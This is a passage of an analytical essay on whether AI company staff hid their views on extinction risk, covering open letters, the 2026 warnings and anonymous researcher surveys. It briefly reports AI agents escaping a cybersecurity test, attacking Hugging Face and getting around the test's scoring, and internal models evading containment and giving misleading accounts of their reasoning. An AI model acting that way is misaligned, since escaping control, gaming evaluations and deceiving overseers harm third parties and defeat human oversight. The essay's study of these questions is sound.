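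Because the men who received the information were chosen at random, the information must have caused the difference. It may have reduced the men's fear of disapproval. It may also have persuaded some of them that women working was more acceptable than they had thought, in which case those men changed their minds rather than revealing a view they already held.

It is uncertain whether the same would happen at an AI company. A Saudi husband could act on his view within his own household, and the disapproval he feared came from men like those whose opinions he had just learned. An AI researcher may fear her managers more than her colleagues. Learning that most colleagues agree with her doesn't protect her shares, and her threshold for speaking out depends on how many of them speak, not how many agree. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Shaping gender norms* suggests that employers experiment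 with how they report staff attitude surveys, but says more research is needed on whether this would change behaviour as it did in Saudi Arabia.

The experiment also depended on the men's guesses being far off and on their believing the true figure when they heard it. AI staff might distrust a figure from their employer, or one based on the few colleagues who answered a survey. On catastrophe, the NLP researchers' average guess was only one percentage point off, so announcing the true figure would have corrected some individuals but barely changed the average. Alignment researchers in 2024 would have learned that their colleagues were more hopeful than they had thought, which might have encouraged the less worried among them to speak up.

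## Public warnings by AI company staff in 2026 as a test of the theory

In 2025 Neel Nanda guessed that fewer than 50 employees out of thousands would speak out against the AI race. A year later, more than 1,100 AI company staff signed a public letter on slowing AI development, and within weeks several were publicly discussing human extinction. The signatories asked for much less than a halt, so Nanda may still have been right. But Kuran's theory predicts a sudden run of warnings like this when a group has been hiding its opinion. The warnings could also have increased because people changed their minds or journalists began to pay attention.

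### From May 2023 to November 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. From then on, an employee of those companies who said that AI might cause extinction was agreeing with her boss. But the statement included no probability of extinction and no criticism of any company, so an employee who gave a probability or criticised a company was still going further than her boss had by signing.

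The events of 2026 began when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania, outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and get around it.

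On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). A copy of the signatory list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

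Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. His post, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", drew over 110 million views, Axios reported. Evan Hubinger backed him the same day and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Others in the industry then spoke out, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. On 11 September Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Amodei published an essay the next day calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him.

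Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, then published filmed interviews with 12 current and former AI company staff at frominside.ai. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called ridiculously high.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

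### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Private opinion | Public statements | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden views came out | Alarmed before July, with little change since | Move towards private opinion | First those with the strongest views or the least to lose, then others |
| Views changed after the July attack | Much more alarmed after July than before | Rise along with private opinion | People who were calm before, as well as those who were already worried |
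| Speaking became cheaper once executives agreed | Alarmed before July, with little change since | Rise after executives speak, but rarely go beyond what executives accept | Cautious employees, once their leaders have spoken |
| Reporters selected alarmed voices | Unchanged, and calmer than news coverage suggests | Rise in the news but not among staff in general | People whom reporters know or who seek them out |

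The explanation based on executives assumes that employees were already hiding their views. It differs from the first explanation in that permission from executives, rather than the example of colleagues, led employees to speak out.

### Had staff been saying it all along?

After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that his comments were "what we've all been saying", only now in public. Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public" and that this was good. The Irish Times also reported similar discussions among researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google, in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

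These messages come close to the evidence the theory needs, because they suggest that people told their colleagues more than they told everyone else. People sometimes falsely claim to have held a newly popular opinion all along, but these employees were writing to colleagues who would have known if that was untrue. Still, "we" may have meant a few dozen like-minded friends, and neither message shows when these conversations began. If they began in July, the group had kept its views from the public for only two months.

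Some evidence of private worry predates the letter. The journalist Jasmine Sun had been interviewing AI researchers off the record, and Qureshi said in introducing a podcast interview with her that some of them thought their technology might kill everyone. A December 2024 survey of AI researchers had also found a median estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, so Hubinger's figure was not unusual when he gave it.

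In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He had worked with such people, but the post does not name them. Amodei's public estimate of a 25 per cent chance of a very bad outcome also suggests that not all executives play down the risk.

The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that Coxon told the BBC some colleagues were thinking of buying rural property because they expected instability soon. Quietly buying a refuge would be better evidence of fear than most conduct, because people don't do it to impress anyone. But we have only Coxon's account, and the colleagues he described were still considering it.

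Many of these opinions had never been secret, though Axios described millions of people discovering them only in September. The prominent researchers among the speakers were mostly repeating their earlier views to a larger audience. Current employees less often said under their own names that their employer had no adequate plan, as Hubinger did. Connor Leahy, who now works for the campaign group ControlAI, told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Leahy is not a neutral witness, since he lobbies for regulation and has since 2023 accused the AI safety community of hiding its views.

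### Did the July attack change minds?

Some people do seem to have changed their minds. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He wrote this hours before Coxon's announcement, so Coxon can't have prompted him. Clark's admission is more believable because anyone who wanted to look far-sighted would have claimed to have worried for years.

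Coxon's account includes both a change of mind and a decision to speak. He told the New York Times that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had increased his concern, and that leaving was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "it kind of snapped". In Kuran's model, a private opinion that grows slowly can lead to a sudden public break like this, because the person shows nothing in public until he reaches his threshold.

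Nine of the people the New York Times interviewed said that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met after the attack to discuss what to do. Many of those present agreed that companies were building AI too fast. Some comments by signatories of the July letter also suggest new beliefs. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, called the recent pace of progress a shock. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the attack a clear warning sign. But hardly any other signatories mentioned the attack in their comments, which were mostly about the speed of progress and competition between companies and countries.

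The change may have begun before the attack. The AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories started to shift in June, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. He attributed the shift to what staff were seeing in internal tests, though he was relying on personal contacts. Anthropic also called in June for a verifiable way to pause AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. If Curran is right, the attack gave staff a vivid example of something that already worried them.

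The same may be true of the November report. Mills' sources said internal models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Employees who saw those results had evidence outsiders lacked, so their alarm could be both recent and sincere.

A change of mind is a weaker explanation for the best-known speakers' warnings. Hubinger and Nanda had worked on AI safety for years and didn't need the attack to persuade them that AI was dangerous. Nanda, who had admitted in 2025 to being guarded on podcasts, gave his estimate on camera in 2026. He may have raised that estimate, but it seems more likely that he became less reluctant to speak than that he changed his mind.

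### Did executives make it safe to speak?

Before Coxon resigned, executives had made it fairly safe for staff to give a general warning. Amodei signed the July letter. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, so OpenAI employees who signed it were agreeing with their employer. On 29 July Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

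Coxon, Hubinger, Steele, Kirsch and Nanda all signed the letter under their own names. Their later statements were much stronger. Signing a mild letter beside their executives, and seeing no one punished for it, may have convinced some of them that they could safely say more.

The number of signatures from each company also fits this explanation. Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, had more than eight times as many signatures as Meta, although Meta employs far more people. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". But people who worry about AI are more likely to join Anthropic, and a larger share of its staff work on frontier models.

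The order of events in September fits less well. Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch all spoke before Amodei published his essay. Six people told the New York Times that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development, so some of the influence probably ran from staff to executives. Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

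If executives' approval makes it safe to speak, we would expect employees who disagree with their executives to stay anonymous. The November report largely fits this prediction. Mills' unnamed sources feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several employees, also unnamed, said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Irving, who told Reuters that companies could simply stop on their own instead of waiting for rivals, had already left OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hubinger is an exception because he criticised Anthropic's lack of a plan while working there.

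Confidentiality could also explain why the November sources were anonymous, since they were describing tests of unreleased models. The companies did not reject the general concern. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

### Whose voices reached the public?

Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are unrepresentative. According to Smartmania, Palisade says on its website that it approached people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. It had published 12 of its 22 recorded interviews, and viewers can't tell whether the other ten people are calmer. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had left the company.

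Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, answering the suspicion that warnings are marketing, told viewers to distrust what she says because a laboratory pays her. The interviews show what a few well-informed people will say on camera, but not what share of their colleagues agree.

The newspaper reports have a similar weakness. The New York Times relied on a dozen employees, and Mills described her sources as familiar with the companies' internal debates, so they may not all have worked there. An employee who thinks the models are safe has little reason to contact a reporter, and that view is less newsworthy.

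Reporters did quote people who were less alarmed. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall found security experts who wanted tighter oversight rather than panic. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air conditioning technician about climate change. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, reportedly dismissed Coxon's warnings outright. But both men have money at stake in AI's growth, and neither works at a company whose staff were issuing the warnings, so their comments don't show how many calm employees the coverage missed.

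Journalists did not choose the signatories of the July letter, so selective reporting can't explain how many people signed. But the number of signatures doesn't show how alarmed the signatories were, because they signed for very different reasons. One signatory, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield, who also signed, wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and another signatory, Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely.

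Selective reporting probably makes AI company staff sound more uniformly worried than they are, but it doesn't explain why named employees began making stronger statements. Approval from executives is the most convincing explanation for the July letter. In September, some people revealed opinions they already held, while others, such as Clark, reported new doubts. Nobody can say how many did each without anonymous answers from the same staff before and after July.

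### How a letter can lower the cost of speaking

An open letter lets many people speak at once, so no one has to go first. Organisers can make this safer still with conditional signing, in which they keep all names secret until a set number of people have signed. If too few sign, they publish nothing.

In group C of the earlier example, each of the ten researchers would speak if one colleague already had, so none of them does. Suppose an organiser offers a letter that will appear only if at least two people sign. Each researcher can sign without risk of being alone, and all ten do.

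In group A, one researcher speaks alone and two others will speak only after two people have. All three would sign a letter that required at least three names, because each would have two co-signers. Once the letter appeared, the researcher with a threshold of 3 would join, then the one with a threshold of 4, and so on until all ten had spoken.

The minimum has to suit the group. With a minimum of two in group A, only the first researcher would sign, because everyone else needs at least two companions, and the letter would never appear. Conditional signing also cannot overcome every penalty. In group B, the contractual penalty of 5 units means the most worried researcher needs one companion, the next needs two, and so on up to ten. With a minimum of five, only the four researchers who need four companions or fewer would sign, and any other minimum would also leave the letter one signature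 short.

With verified anonymous signatures, the organisers check where each signatory works, then publish her employer but not her name. This removes most of the penalty for signing, as long as the organisers keep her name secret. It also helps people who are still undecided, because a Google engineer who sees dozens of anonymous signatures from Google learns that many of her colleagues have signed. But readers have to trust the organisers' checks, and an anonymous signature carries none of the authority of a well-known name.

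The July letter allowed anonymous signatures. akrolsmir's copy has 267 anonymous signatures, just under a quarter of the total, nearly all listed with the names of frontier companies. The Hill reported that six of the 13 signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter were anonymous. The lower share in 2026 suggests that signing had become less frightening, but the 2024 signatories were criticising their employers, while those of 2026 were asking for something that several employers supported. It is more surprising that 267 people still withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to keep their names off the internet.

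Organisers also decide whose names to publish. The Center for AI Safety verified signatories of the 2023 statement by email and published only the names of people above a certain standing, to give the statement more authority. The 2026 list includes recruiters and account executives as well as chief scientists, so junior staff could sign too.

The letter probably did not use conditional signing, since no minimum number of signatures appears in akrolsmir's copy of the list or the accompanying comments. Publishing more than 1,100 entries on the first day gave signatories much of the protection that conditional signing would have. People who signed early still had to trust that others would follow, though the presence of senior executives may have reassured them.

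Some signatories hoped the list itself would change what people expected of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once people at laboratories in the United States and China saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

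## Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

Of the signatories to the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, 267 withheld their names from the public, but they could only endorse a text that somebody else had written. An anonymous survey lets each person give her own estimate of the risk. It also removes most of the reputational utility in Kuran's model, because colleagues can't punish or praise an answer if they don't know who gave it.

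Other motives can still distort anonymous answers. A researcher who has spent twenty years on AI may not want to admit, even to herself, that her work could end in catastrophe. Another may expect newspapers to report a high average and regulators to respond, so she lowers her estimate out of loyalty to the field. Someone who wants regulation may raise hers to encourage that response, and anonymity makes this easier because nobody can ask her to defend the number.

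Deliberate exaggeration distorts an average more than a median. Suppose 1,489 researchers answer, the median is 10 per cent, and 50 people who believe 10 per cent write 100 instead. The average rises by 50 × 90 ÷ 1,489, or about 3 percentage points. The median probably doesn't change, because those 50 people were already at the middle of the range and only moved up.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, has run the longest series of such surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

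Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the survey's method. AI Impacts drew its sample from researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

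The main question on extreme risk is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the average 18.3 per cent. Two other versions of the question brought the total to 1,489 answers, with an average of 18.2 per cent. Across all three, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

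These anonymous answers are not much calmer than the public warnings of 2026. Neel Nanda's estimate of "10 per cent or more" would have put him near the middle of the sample. But 49 per cent of respondents gave less than 10 per cent, so researchers were not uniformly frightened.

The median for the main question doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, while the average rose by only about 2 points. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers from 2023 and found an average of 16.2 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few change their answers. If two or three in every hundred respondents in 2024 had said 5 rather than 10, the overall median would have been below 10.

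Researchers disagreed widely, which neither median shows. In 2023, the middle 90 per cent of answers to the main question ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, according to Kauk.

In the 2024 survey, researchers were also asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. One reader of Ngo's essay had suggested that people can now admit to believing in extinction risk but don't dare to call for policies that match. If fear alone explained why researchers don't call for a slowdown, we would expect most of them to favour one when answering anonymously. A third chose a faster pace, so much of the disagreement about pace is probably sincere.

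AI Impacts thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the conferences from which it is drawn. The survey therefore reaches fewest of the people with the strongest financial reasons to hide their views. Other surveys have tried to reach them directly by sampling only company employees.

### How much the wording matters

In October 2023 AI Impacts put nearly the same questions to 2,778 researchers, and it reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 15 per cent of those it contacted took part. It assigned each respondent at random to one of three versions of the extinction question:

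| Version | Median answer in 2023 (per cent) |
|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5 |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10 |

A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so the third probability can't exceed the first, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but random assignment should have made the groups alike on average. Perhaps people find a catastrophe more likely when the question names a way it could happen. Respondents' preference for round numbers may also have exaggerated a small difference.

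Everyone also received a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the median answer was again 5 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), a reply to critics by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that these results together support a median of at least 5 per cent. It also points out that at least 95 per cent of respondents answered some version of each question. Only a quarter answered the 100-year version, which had led some readers to conclude that most people skipped the subject.

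Wording affected another forecast far more. According to Portfolio, respondents in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. Anyone who gives experts' numerical estimates to a legislator ought to include the question the experts were asked.

Some respondents may also use "5 per cent" loosely to mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These participants' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and that many people gave answers well above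 10 per cent, which are hard to read as attempts to express a tiny number. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once.

The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and no one knows how respondents divided their estimates between the two. Grace thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, because some respondents described other disasters in their written comments. People can easily miss this distinction when they cite the survey. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises the median view as about "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But a researcher could have answered 10 per cent because they saw that chance of humanity surviving under the permanent control of machines, and almost no chance of extinction.

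### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London (UCL), seems to contradict AI Impacts. The UCL team used a large online repository of research papers to identify 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers since 2020, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran for a month in the summer of 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

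The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 respondents answered. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and jobs at 7.1. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent.

Both results can be correct, because UCL asked researchers what worries them most, while AI Impacts asked them to estimate a probability. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that faked videos will corrupt elections and a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy or disempower humanity. She could honestly tell UCL that misinformation worries her most and give AI Impacts an estimate of 10 per cent. If every researcher agreed with her, UCL would find nobody whose main worry was existential risk,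 and AI Impacts would report a median of 10 per cent. Conversely, a researcher who puts the chance at 2 per cent may still worry about extinction most because it would be so much worse than anything else.

AI Impacts' own data show the same pattern. According to Portfolio, 83 per cent of respondents in 2024 said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Only 46 per cent of the same sample, whose median estimate for catastrophe was 10 per cent, said this of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. That is still far more than the 3.4 per cent in the UCL survey, because AI Impacts' respondents could express concern about every item on its list, while UCL's had to pick a single worry.

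The 3.4 per cent figure also leaves out related answers. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent) and disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately, though AI Impacts' question covers at least some of these. The four categories total at most 10.4 per cent, and probably less because some answers fell into more than one category. That is a minority, but about as large as the leading category, malicious use.

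### What the two teams say about each other

O'Donovan and colleagues think the way AI Impacts surveys researchers undermines the value of its findings. In their view, the approach treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and asking for a single probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. Individual predictions differ so widely that most must be far from correct. But Grace argues that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and adds that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. Even a poor forecast can disprove that claim, because it still shows what the researchers believe.

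An inaccurate answer can still measure private opinion, as long as it is sincere. The more serious problem is that some respondents may have had no opinion before they took the survey. A researcher who has never thought about extinction and writes 5 per cent to get to the next page isn't revealing a view she had been hiding from her colleagues.

The charge that the survey steers people towards thinking about extinction is weaker. According to AI Impacts, half of respondents in 2023 saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.

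Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of 4 per cent, which counts only the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 per cent because they include all 7,595 who started the survey. On the stricter count, AI Impacts' response rate for 2024 would be about 8 per cent (1,580 of 19,874). Grace also complains that UCL didn't choose its population transparently, but the 2026 paper describes a random draw from a clearly defined list. She has a stronger objection that the UCL team doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. O'Donovan and colleagues sent two reminders but paid nothing, and they accept that people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

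### The people who don't reply

Some researchers decline these surveys because of their views on AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions reflected the perspective of people who fear extinction. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many others had done the same. The reader argued that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently from those who did.

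Low response rates leave a lot of room for nonresponse bias. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, 100 reply, and 40 of those are worried. The true share of worried researchers could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if none of the 900 who didn't reply is worried, to 94 per cent, if all of them are. The replies alone can't narrow this range, and neither can a larger survey with the same response rate.

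The range narrows once we make an assumption about how often worried and unworried people reply. The table shows what would have to be true for each possible result.

| True share worried | Worried people among the 900 silent | Worried people who reply | Unworried people who reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 100% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 60 | 40% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 160 | 20% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 360 | 10% | 10% |
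| 60% | 560 | 6.7% | 15% |
| 94% | 900 | 4.3% | 100% |

The extremes are implausible because they would require every worried researcher, or every unworried one, to reply. A true share of 20 per cent is more plausible. Worried researchers would have to reply at about 2.7 times the rate of unworried ones, which could happen if the invitation said the survey was about human extinction.

### AI Impacts' checks

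The invitation to the 2023 survey described its subject only as "the future of AI progress". To give people without strong opinions a reason to answer, AI Impacts wrote to researchers individually, sent reminders and paid about $50 for a completed survey. Recipients could still look at the first three pages before deciding whether to take part, and the third mentioned extinction. But only about 15 per cent of those who opened the survey left without answering any questions, and many of them probably left before reaching the third page.

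Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey. Grace calculated that if everyone who dropped out or skipped the last extinction question had been among the least worried, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5 per cent.

Her most persuasive check uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as in the whole sample. Only 10.3 per cent called the subject a particular interest, which limits how many committed safety researchers could have taken part. Safety researchers seem keener than most to answer, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But they can't have produced the 5 per cent median,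 because it is the same without the respondents who were even moderately interested.

This check doesn't measure the opinions of researchers who didn't respond. Among people who have thought little about AI's effects, those who feel vaguely uneasy may still reply more often than those who find the subject silly. The invitation's vagueness makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

AI Impacts also looked up the gender and education of many people who hadn't replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as researchers overall, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up only about a tenth of the population, so this had little effect on the results. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to take part as the average, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for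 their lower response rate would slightly raise the survey's estimates of those risks.

Two other checks provide weaker evidence. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no clear effect on response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2024 she asked people why they had declined to take part. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of nonparticipants replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One expected it to encourage calls for slowing AI progress, and the other to draw attention from systemic problems to long-term risks.

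Most of these checks concern the 2023 survey. In 2024 the response rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent, which left more room for nonresponse bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a different bias: surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner, which could raise or lower their estimates of the danger.

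### Unfamiliar arguments

A low risk estimate in an anonymous survey may reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments for worrying about AI. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Even so, 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

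If unfamiliarity explains low concern, these experts aren't hiding anything, and better guarantees of anonymity wouldn't change their answers. But concern may instead lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Some experts may also know the arguments by different names, and an expert can understand an argument and still reject it.

The larger surveys only partly support Field's explanation. AI Impacts reports that people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines considered catastrophe about as likely as other respondents did, or somewhat more likely. In the UCL survey, 5 per cent of researchers who considered AGI inevitable were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. Researchers' concern about these risks may therefore depend as much on what they expect AI to become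 as on which arguments they have heard.

### Comparing named and anonymous answers

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys approximate researchers' private opinions, but they cannot be used to measure how much researchers falsify their views, because nobody has matched the results with what the same researchers say in public. The surveys also predate the attack on Hugging Face by more than 18 months, so they cannot show whether it changed researchers' views.

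Two small polls came later. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced AI systems to develop more slowly, and 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* (2026), three mathematics professors at one Swedish university gave 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said too little was known to give an estimate. The samples are too small and the questions too different to measure a change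 since 2024.

To measure the effect of anonymity, a survey would have to assign researchers at random to answer either anonymously or under their own names. AI Impacts already assigns researchers at random to different questions, so it could add this comparison fairly easily. The main difficulty would be refusals. Suppose a survey tells 500 researchers that their answers will be anonymous and another 500 that their names will be published. In the first group, 480 answer, and their average estimate is 18 per cent. In the second, 300 answer, and their average is 12 per cent. The named group may have lowered their estimates, or the most worried people in it may have declined to answer.

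The organisers could distinguish between these explanations by first asking everyone a similar question anonymously, such as AI Impacts' question about extremely bad outcomes. If those who later refused to be named had given unusually high first answers, their refusal would be evidence of self-censorship. If those who agreed to be named then gave lower figures than people in the anonymous group with similar first answers, that would be evidence of knowledge falsification. Some people would probably stay close to their first answer to seem consistent, even when named, so the experiment would tend to underestimate the effect.

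## Anonymous surveys of AI company staff

A frontier AI company that surveys its own staff knows that they work there, but they have reason to guard their answers because the company may be the organisation they fear most. Staff may trust an outside group more, but that group has no payroll to check. Without proof of employment, anyone with the link can claim to work at OpenAI, but if the group asks for proof, such as a message from a work email address, it learns who is answering.

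A few impostors can distort a small survey. Suppose 100 genuine employees reply and 30 of them want to halt AI development. If 25 campaigners pose as employees and all say they want a halt, the result rises from 30 to 44 per cent. Company loyalists could lower it in the same way.

Two organisations could divide the work of running a survey. The first checks each person's employment and hands out a random code without recording who received which. The second collects the answers and accepts each code once, but never learns anyone's name. Employees still have to trust that the first organisation kept no record of who received which code. That organisation also knows who asked for a code, and employers might want that information.

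### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a survey for staff at six frontier AI companies. The core part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The survey covers what concerns staff could raise, how companies evaluate those concerns, which channels exist for reporting them, and barriers to speaking up.

Respondents reach the survey through what AIWI calls verified entry points. These depend on how AIWI recruited them and give it an initial idea of who they are and where they work. AIWI doesn't explain the details. If each entry point were a link shared within one company, the link would reveal a respondent's employer even if she skipped that question. A link sent to only one person would be the most reliable way to verify her, but it would also give her the least anonymity.

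AIWI also asks about trivial details that only someone inside these companies should know, and removes responses that contradict themselves. The table shows what each precaution can and can't do.

| Precaution | Threat it reduces | Threat that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Verified entry points | Outsiders posing as staff | Someone forwards the link, or the link itself reveals the employer |
| Insider-knowledge questions | Outsiders who obtain the link | Former staff can pass, and one employee could answer twice |
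| Removing contradictory responses | Careless or malicious answers | A consistent liar gets through, and an unusual but honest employee may not |
| Optional employer question | Identification from a combination of answers | Other answers may give the employer away, and AIWI can't tell how many people each company contributed |
| Contact details stored apart from answers | A leak of the answers exposing names | Matching times in the two files could link them, if both record times |
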